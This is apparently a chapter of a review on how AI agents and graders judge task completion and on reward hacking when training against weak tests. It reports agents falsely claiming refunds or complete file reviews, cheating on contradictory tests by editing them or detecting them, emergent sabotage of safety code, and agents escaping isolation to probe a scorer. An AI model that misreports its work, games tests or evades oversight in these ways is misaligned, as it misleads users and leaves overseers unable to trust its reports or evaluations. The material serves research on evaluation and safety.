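Kobayashi and colleagues first checked that the sequence model represented sub-goals. On the grid, a simple classifier could partly read the current sub-goal from the activations. Its accuracy was about 50 per cent in the middle of the network, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four sub-goals. They also used the correct labels to train one controller for each sub-goal. With these controllers turned on in the right order, the model solved longer courses than any in the recordings. This is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy because it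 shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour.

### Rewarding the controller's choices

The final test on the grid was a course of twelve colours, twice as long as those in the recordings. An agent that sampled individual actions from the sequence model would complete it about once in a million attempts. An agent that chose sub-goals would make only six choices, each among four pairs. If it chose at random but carried out every choice perfectly, it would succeed once in 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 attempts.

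The researchers call stage 4 *internal reinforcement learning*. It reached a high success rate on both tasks, while every alternative failed within a million attempts:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| GRPO on individual actions | Too few successes to learn from |
| CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | Success stayed near zero |
| Controller that takes a new code at every step | Started relatively well but did not improve |
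| Controller and sequence model trained together | Success stayed near zero |
| Internal reinforcement learning | Learned both tasks |

(The ant's results are relative to those of the expert, which completed only about 70 per cent of such courses.)

The third row suggests that sub-goals helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. The controller in that row found some successes early on, but it made a new choice at every step, and each choice had to be given credit or blame. The controller in the fourth row usually switched once at the start and never again, a collapse much like those of option-critic. Freezing the sequence model preserved the sub-goals it had already learned.

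These results are weak evidence about large language models. Kobayashi and colleagues trained small networks on expert recordings of tasks built from a handful of distinct sub-goals, then tested them on the same sub-goals in new orders. Software repair has no such fixed set, and a new bug may need a step that the model has never seen. The researchers also knew the right sub-goals, so they could confirm that the switches came at the right times. They themselves urge caution because the set-up was so controlled. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found some separate evidence of planning inside large models: a language model writing a poem had often chosen a rhyming word before it began the line. However, choosing a word a few tokens ahead is much simpler than organising hours of work.

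### Readable and unreadable sub-goals

A written sub-goal lets a person spot a bad plan before the agent acts on it, such as a refund checklist that begins with "delete the customer's account". It can also have its own test, which a simple program can sometimes run. The internal method needs no such tests, because the switching unit ends each sub-goal and reward comes only from the final result, so there is no judge of intermediate steps for the agent to exploit. But the switching unit can still end a sub-goal at the wrong moment, and nobody can read the internal code to find out what the agent was trying to do.

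Experiments can show what a code means, but so far only roughly. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then switched them on in the middle of other attempts. This raised the share of attempts in which the ant reached that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a move between colours that was absent from the recordings, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes clearly had an effect, but the ant still missed the colour most of the time, so a safety inspector who labelled a code "go to blue" would usually have predicted the wrong result.

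Readable sub-goals can also mislead. The agent may write "find the second roll" and then do something else, or, like the HiPER agents, rewrite its sub-goal so often that it has very little effect on what the agent does. Researchers can test this as they did with the codes, by swapping one written sub-goal for another mid-attempt and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

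## How agents and graders decide that a task is finished, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chat agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare. The agent is a language model that can read and change the airline's database. Three parties could declare this task done. The agent does so when it stops and reports the result. A second language model, the *judge*, can read a record of the attempt and pass or fail it. A program can compare the final state of the database with the correct one. All three are success tests, but they use different evidence and make different mistakes:

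| Who decides | Evidence | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own actions and the replies from its tools | It reports a refund that it never made | It keeps working after the refund has gone through |
| A judge | A record of the attempt, often with the agent's closing message | It believes a confident message | It fails an agent that took an unusual but valid route |
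| A program | The final state | It passes a refund that needed a manager's approval and didn't get it | It rejects a correct result that the programmer didn't foresee |

Researchers usually measure the first two against the third, so most of the error rates below are only as accurate as the program.

### Claiming work that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 attempts by eight model families at simulated customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark where a program checks the final state. Advani used word patterns to sort the closing messages of failed attempts into false claims, honest admissions and unclear cases. In Advani's example of a false claim, the agent announces a refund of $686, but the database has no record of one. People checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5 per cent.

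| Domain | Failed attempts | Failures with a false claim of success | False claims as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 0.4% |

If every successful attempt also ended with a claim of success, about 12 per cent of those claims in the first two domains were false. The share of failed attempts in which the model claimed success ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to infer that an action had worked instead of checking.

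In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. This may be why false claims were so rare there, but Advani cautions that a single domain of this kind can't establish the cause.

Agents also overstate how much they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was short enough for every model to read in full. A program counted a file as opened if at least one line of its text appeared in the record of the run. Even by this standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent).

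Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agents' reports with these measurements. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5 per cent, it didn't mention that its reading was incomplete. The combined rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

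These figures are high partly because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the collections large, as simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five collections. The results show that current models will do this on long, tedious tasks, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

False claims also occur in single replies. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), assistants with no tools falsely claimed in 8.7 per cent of replies to have done something, and in another 37.2 per cent promised something they couldn't do. When assistants had a tool for saving preferences, they reported saving a preference in 10.4 per cent of replies although they hadn't used the tool.

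### Stopping too early and too late

An agent can also stop early without claiming to have finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research project. In four turns and about 65 seconds, it wrote a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then wrote that it was ready for its next instruction, although nobody was there to give one, and ended the run without doing any experiments.

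The opposite mistake is to reach the goal and not notice. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The agent saw only what was in front of it, and nothing told it whether an action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, which a program compared with the simulator's hidden state. The program therefore gave two scores:

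| Model | Task done | Task done and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |

The second and third models were almost equally good at the tasks, but InternVL3.5 got no credit for more than half of the tasks it completed. It often used up its steps without filing a report. GPT-5.4 more often failed by filing a false report. An ordinary benchmark would score all of these failures the same as never finding the lamp. Telling the agents whether each action had worked helped them complete more tasks, but improved only some models' reports.

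Software agents have more evidence, because they can run code, but they still tend to continue after success. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's changes to the code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports in open-source projects. The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. The first three columns of figures are medians for solved tasks, and the last is the share of runs that reached a correct version and then ended with a wrong one:

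| Model and benchmark | First correct version | Final step | Steps after the first correct version | Correct version lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | step 30 | step 48 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | step 34 | step 54 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | step 38 | step 95 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | step 50 | step 108 | 54% | 8% |

About half to two-thirds of the extra steps went on checking, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading more code. Some of this work was justified, because the agent doesn't know that its first correct version is correct. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8 per cent of the Verified tasks, but by the paper's figures it would have solved only about 36 per cent if it had always stopped after its first edit. Laguna-XS.2's rate on the Multilingual tasks would have fallen from 48 to about 25 per cent. Further work therefore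 fixed many more attempts than it broke, though a better stopping rule could have kept most of that benefit with fewer steps.

### Judges that read the record

A company can't write a program to check the result of every customer's request, so a judge that reads the conversation is an attractive alternative. Advani tested whether five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could distinguish false claims of success from real successes. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification.

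The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. The best result, 0.64, came from removing the closing message. The judges found an honest admission of failure more doubtful than a false claim of success in 70 to 82 per cent of pairs. Such a judge is likely to catch the failures an agent admits and miss the more important ones that it claims as successes. These judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

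How often model judges agree with people depends on the question. In Advani's study, GPT-5 was given definitions of a false claim and an honest admission, and its labels matched people's 83.5 per cent of the time. That question was fairly easy because it concerned what an agent claimed, not whether the claim was true. Tianci Xue and colleagues reported in 2025 that their judge agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time on whether web agents had completed their tasks. The same year, Xing Han Lù and colleagues compared twelve judges' verdicts with expert reviews of 1,302 attempts by web agents. No judge was right about more than 70 per cent of the attempts it marked as successful.

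The last two results are consistent, for the same reason that an accurate success detector can be wrong about most of the attempts it passes when a robot is a beginner. If an agent succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts and a judge is right about 85 per cent of both successes and failures, nearly three in ten of the attempts the judge passes are failures.

### Judges that inspect the system

A record of an agent's actions may not show whether the task succeeded. For example, a screenshot can show an agent typing a command to change a file's permissions but not whether the permissions changed. A judge with access to the computer can check the permissions directly.

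Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, compared judges of both kinds on agents that operate a desktop computer. Their own judge works in two stages. A model first writes a checklist for the particular task, without using any tools. It sees the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, because the agent's claims about its own success may be wrong. A second model then goes through the checklist by running commands, opening windows and retrieving old screenshots. The scores below combine the share of passes that are right with the share of successes that the judge passes, and the benchmark's own scripts supplied the correct answers. All four judges used GPT-5.6 Terra:

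| Judge | Evidence | Score for task completion |
|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 43.5 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots | 56.7 |
| VAGEN | Screenshots and inspection | 68.7 |
| SCOUT | Inspection with a checklist | 74.5 |

Inspection probably accounts for much of the difference between the second and third rows, but the comparison isn't exact. Judges that inspect the system need it in the state the agent left it, so they assessed new runs by the same agent. It is less certain that the checklist helps in judging completion, because VAGEN did slightly better than SCOUT when a different agent did the tasks.

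The checklist mattered much more for detecting harm. In one run, an agent converted a receipt to another format by uploading it to an outside website. The resulting file was fine, and a judge without a checklist passed the run as safe. SCOUT's checklist included a question about private data, so SCOUT examined the upload and marked the run unsafe. On harm detection, SCOUT scored 75.4 and ZeroGUI, which read screenshots, scored 69.1. VAGEN scored only 29.4 despite having access to the system.

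### When the route is part of the goal

The receipt also shows why a correct final state may not be enough. Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, give a simpler case, a robot that has to grill meat and serve it. Meat on the plate counts as success only if the robot's history shows that it cooked the meat first. Their success test therefore checks both the final position of every object and whether the required steps happened. Checking the steps has the same effect as adding a record of completed steps to the state.

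Office work has rules about every step. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, define success for an attempt with actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ in states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ as

$$J = C \times P(s_0,a_0) \times P(s_1,a_1) \times \cdots$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal or correctly reported that it couldn't do so safely, and each $P$ is 1 if company policy allowed that action in that state. One forbidden action makes $J$ zero, whatever the agent does afterwards. The system therefore uses a program to check each action before the agent carries it out.

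Even that program can go wrong if it lacks information. In one example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes its priority, but the tool's reply doesn't include this change. A later transfer then looks permissible but breaks the rules. A tool's success message confirms that the tool accepted a request, but the database may still not be in the state the agent expects.

The history can't replace the final state either, because agents undo their own work. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controlling a simulated robot arm, uses both. The agent ends an attempt by calling a "finish" tool, but a separate program decides whether it succeeded. Where the order of steps matters, the program checks a log of events, but a condition that no longer holds at the end doesn't count. This catches a common failure, in which one stage disturbs or blocks another,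 much as in Sussman's blocks problem. On the hardest tasks, just over half of the stages that GPT-6 Astra began but failed involved this kind of interference.

Advani cites a 2026 study by Cao and colleagues of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The study suggests that between 27 and 78 per cent of the benchmark's reported successes contained a breach of procedure, such as a skipped policy check, that grading only the final state missed. The exact rates are uncertain because the study relied partly on language-model judges to find the breaches.

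### Programmed tests that are wrong

Automated tests can reject good work and accept bad work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people had already screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the original programmer chose but that isn't in the bug report. Because OpenAI selected problems that models failed, the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, had faulty tests. In another audit in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.

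There is also evidence that incorrect patches (sets of code changes) can pass the tests. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu compared patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests with the fixes that the projects had actually adopted. Of the passing patches, 29.6 per cent behaved differently from the adopted fix. Of the differing patches they inspected by hand, 28.6 per cent were certainly wrong. This suggests that at least 8 per cent of all the passing patches were wrong.

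A patch can also fix the bug and still be unusable. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that maintainers of these projects would not have merged about half of the test-passing patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. That figure accounts for maintainers also rejecting some human-written fixes. Some rejections were about code quality, so whether these patches are false positives depends on whether the goal is to remove the bug or to produce code that the project will accept.

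These errors affect the rates given earlier. When Cim and colleagues count a run as having broken a correct patch, the agent may occasionally have improved a patch that the tests wrongly accepted. According to Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, the airline part of τ²-bench contains errors in its reference answers, so some of the claims that Advani counted as false in that part may have been true.

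### What helps

One remedy is to let an agent stop only when it has evidence that the task is done. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested such a rule by starting agents partway through unfinished tasks. Agents stopped without sufficient evidence in 40 of 66 runs with an ordinary controller and in none of 66 under the rule. Agents under the rule also completed the task slightly more often overall, 97 times out of 132 compared with 92. The effect on stopping is large, but it comes from 24 tasks with artificial tools. A strict rule can also make an agent continue after it has finished, if the evidence it needs is hard to get.

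*From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that use phone apps. Text typed into a form counts as a draft, pressing "Save" counts as an attempt, and only a visible confirmation counts as done. Tracking progress this way raised a model's success rate from 12.0 to 28.2 per cent, but the method also keeps a list of what remains to be done, so the confirmations may not account for all of the gain.

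There is good evidence for separate verifiers that can check the system or have learned from correct examples. Advani trained a simple classifier on word counts from labelled conversations. When people could review only a tenth of all attempts, it found 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of the attempts it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when moved from airline to retail tasks. It also misclassified about a fifth to a quarter of honest admissions when they were rewritten in a confident style.

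Adding more agents does not by itself provide a verifier. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents, the agents opened more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report concealed this in 83 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

Tests are more useful if their author hasn't seen the solution. A model that reads faulty code may assume the code's behaviour is correct and write tests that expect it. In experiments with eleven language models in 2024, Dong Huang and colleagues found that tests written from incorrect code were 47 per cent worse at detecting bugs in real projects than tests written from correct code. Giving the model a description of what the code should do improved the tests. This supports writing tests from the bug report, although the study didn't measure whether agents that use such tests are better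 at deciding when to stop.

Developers can also let agents report that a task is impossible. In 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could stop and flag the problem instead, it cheated on about a tenth of the tasks, down from about half. The effect was smaller for some other models.

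Rewarding models for admitting that they can't do a task may not make them admit that they left a possible but tedious one unfinished. After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change and found that they still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Those agents could have read the remaining files, so the honest report would have been that they hadn't finished, rather than that the task was impossible.

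An agent that can give up will sometimes do so too soon. *BAGEN* (2026) measured this by ending each attempt as soon as the model predicted that it couldn't succeed. This saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the largest share of tokens, but also abandoned the largest share of the attempts that would have succeeded (6.6 per cent).

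## What training against a weak success test does, 2016 to 2026

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

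More practice wouldn't have helped, as an example with invented figures shows. If each target is worth 10 points, a racer who hits 30 targets and finishes in 96 seconds scores 300. A boat that circles instead, hitting three targets every 8 seconds, completes 12 circles in the same time and scores 360. Finishing earns no points, so circling is the better policy, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

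The boat really had hit a target each time it was rewarded, but the reward didn't test for the final goal. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, so the boat failed in the same way as the bicycle that rode in circles. Rewarding each target only once and adding a reward for finishing would have removed the incentive to circle.

### One mistaken pass in eight

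When a language model is trained with GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group, a single test error can have a large effect. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong but the test passes one by mistake, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. When two of eight attempts really succeed, each gets +1.73. The seven attempts that failed the test get −0.38 each, although they are no worse than the one that passed. A lone pass on a very hard problem is also especially likely to be false, as with the robot that rarely succeeds.

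Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a test is wrong than on whether the model can learn to cause the error. When errors are random, each false positive reinforces a different wrong answer, and later groups mostly undo the effect. But a trick that fools the test every time becomes more common with each pass, which leads to more passes.

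### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to this kind of training. Subtracting the group's mean cancels anything the test does equally to right and wrong answers. The remaining signal depends on

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

A test that passes 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The model therefore keeps learning as long as $J$ is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect test. If $J$ is zero the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues flipped test results at random while training a small Qwen model to write Python, and learning reversed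 direction at a $J$ of zero, as the theory predicts.

In theory, a noisy test with a positive $J$ eventually produces as good a model as a perfect test does, but real training runs end sooner. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments, a $J$ of 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

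Some models tolerate far more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong, although the theory predicts that it would only learn more slowly.

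The theory also assumes that errors don't depend on how the model writes its answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a checker that rejected 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, and passed 20 per cent of wrong answers. $J$ was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, but training against this checker lowered a small model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent.

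Cai and colleagues propose correcting the reward for the test's known error rates. If a test passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, they replace the reward $r$ with $(r-0.1)/0.7$. A pass then counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so they apply the correction after the rescaling. A second version needs only the false negative rate, and the model in the format experiment reached 31.9 per cent with it.

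They also trained four models with real checkers instead of simulated errors. The table gives average scores on the same six benchmarks. For the last column, a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rule-based checker with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
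| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

Training against the judge gave the worst results for every model and left the Llama model below its starting point. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, while judges more often accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and a language-model verifier. The checker had 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives, and the verifier had 16.2 per cent false negatives and 33.6 per cent false positives. The verifier's $J$ is about 0.5, so if its errors were random, they should slow learning but not reverse it.

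### Errors that a model can repeat

Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, planted different errors in the checker for some arithmetic tasks. With correct rewards, the model reached 85.6 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3 per cent when it accepted any answer that began with "Certainly". The model didn't learn to exploit an error that worked only half the time, presumably because solving the problems brought more reward.

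The test's error rate before training is a poor predictor of such a collapse, as it was with the robot that discovered the trolley. If a model writes "python" in one in a thousand wrong answers, the checker at first passes only 0.1 per cent of wrong answers, and $J$ is close to 1.

Models also exploit errors in the success test that nobody planted. In one experiment with a language-model judge, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

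*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how reward can rise while the model gets worse. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of passes that are false. If the test never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$. If training then raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward rises by 0.3, but the share of right answers falls from 0.45 to 0.40. False passes also contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training tends to reinforce them more strongly as they become more common.

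A model trained against a test with many gaps does not always learn to exploit them. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, passed about 15 per cent of a model's programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected. Training against the original tests raised the reward by 8.4 points and accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, but false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. The gaps probably differed from problem to problem, so the model had no single trick to learn. The original tests also made fewer errors than the comparison suggested, because only about half of the disputed programs proved wrong on inspection.

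Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on the model. When models could overwrite their own test program, only two of eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then trained six models to imitate recorded solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, so it is hard to say how typical any of these results are.

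### Gains from random rewards

Some experiments suggest that the reward hardly matters. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. By Rad's formula, random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so the model should learn nothing from them.

The gain seems to have come largely from what the model already knew. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for a Llama model or eventually harmed it. Gupta and Joshi report a sign that the Qwen model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for the Llama model.

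Memorised answers may not explain all of the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on LiveMathBench, a test with less sign of memorisation. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers in the expected form. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that a prompt can draw out a useful skill the model already has, and that some random updates then happen to reinforce it. Others suspect that the gains come from limits on the size of each training update, which can favour what the model already tends to do.

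These results are therefore poor evidence that a weak success test is good enough, but they show that a rising benchmark score isn't proof that the reward taught the model anything. Training a second copy on random rewards is a useful check, especially if the benchmark is older than the model.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how readily finished models cheat on tests they can see, using the contradictory coding tests described earlier. The researchers based these on software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. In one puzzle, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so every pass counted as cheating.

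When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the 349 software tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the 103 puzzles. When the software tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and o3 on 49 per cent. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test, or that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text.

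The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The loosest prompt told the agents to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating may reflect uncertainty about which instruction took priority. That explanation is less convincing for the main results, which used strict prompts.

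Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised their average success on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent. The experiment can't show how the models acquired the tendency, because the researchers didn't train them.

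### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in a series of simple environments they could exploit, then gave them harder ones. The models rewrote their own reward function in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and in a few of those they also hid the change.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a much stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. Around the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for other misconduct, such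 as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Changing the training prompt worked better. When the prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated in over 99 per cent of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model's actions and rewards were similar with and without this statement, so the other misconduct seems to depend partly on whether the model learns to treat cheating as a violation.

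The study shows that such spread can happen under realistic training, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where they would work. Changing the prompt also does nothing to fix the original problem, because a model that passes coding tests by cheating still hasn't written working code.

### A measurement that cheating made unreliable

Cheating also makes it difficult to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored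 those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first method, which METR normally uses, may underestimate the model, since an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out, though it seems fairer, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research.

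The following month, OpenAI's agents went much further to find out how a test worked. During an evaluation of their ability to exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The evaluation had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, as *ImpossibleBench* does on purpose, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They also mistakenly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers.

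The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' messages and written reasoning, and OpenAI could redact parts of their report. Their account doesn't establish that training against weak tests caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct.

### Stronger tests and outside checks

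The most direct remedy is to fix the test. In the MBPP experiments, 16 sample answers per problem were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes. On puzzles where a model had to find a general rule from labelled examples, models had learned to list the examples' labels instead, and the checker accepted this. A stricter checker also tested each answer on a version of the puzzle with the same structure but different names, where a memorised list fails. With this checker, real performance tracked reward.

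But repairs can introduce new errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models wrote to repair a set of coding tasks were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Judges are also hard to repair completely. Training a judge on the short phrases that had fooled it cut false positives from an average of 655 per training run to 42 and prevented all eight collapses in the experiment, but a new search found phrases that fooled the repaired judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

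Developers can also hide the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that this reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored the lost performance, though an agent could still write code that recognised a particular test. Hiding the tests also fails if agents can find out about them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation by using some of its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

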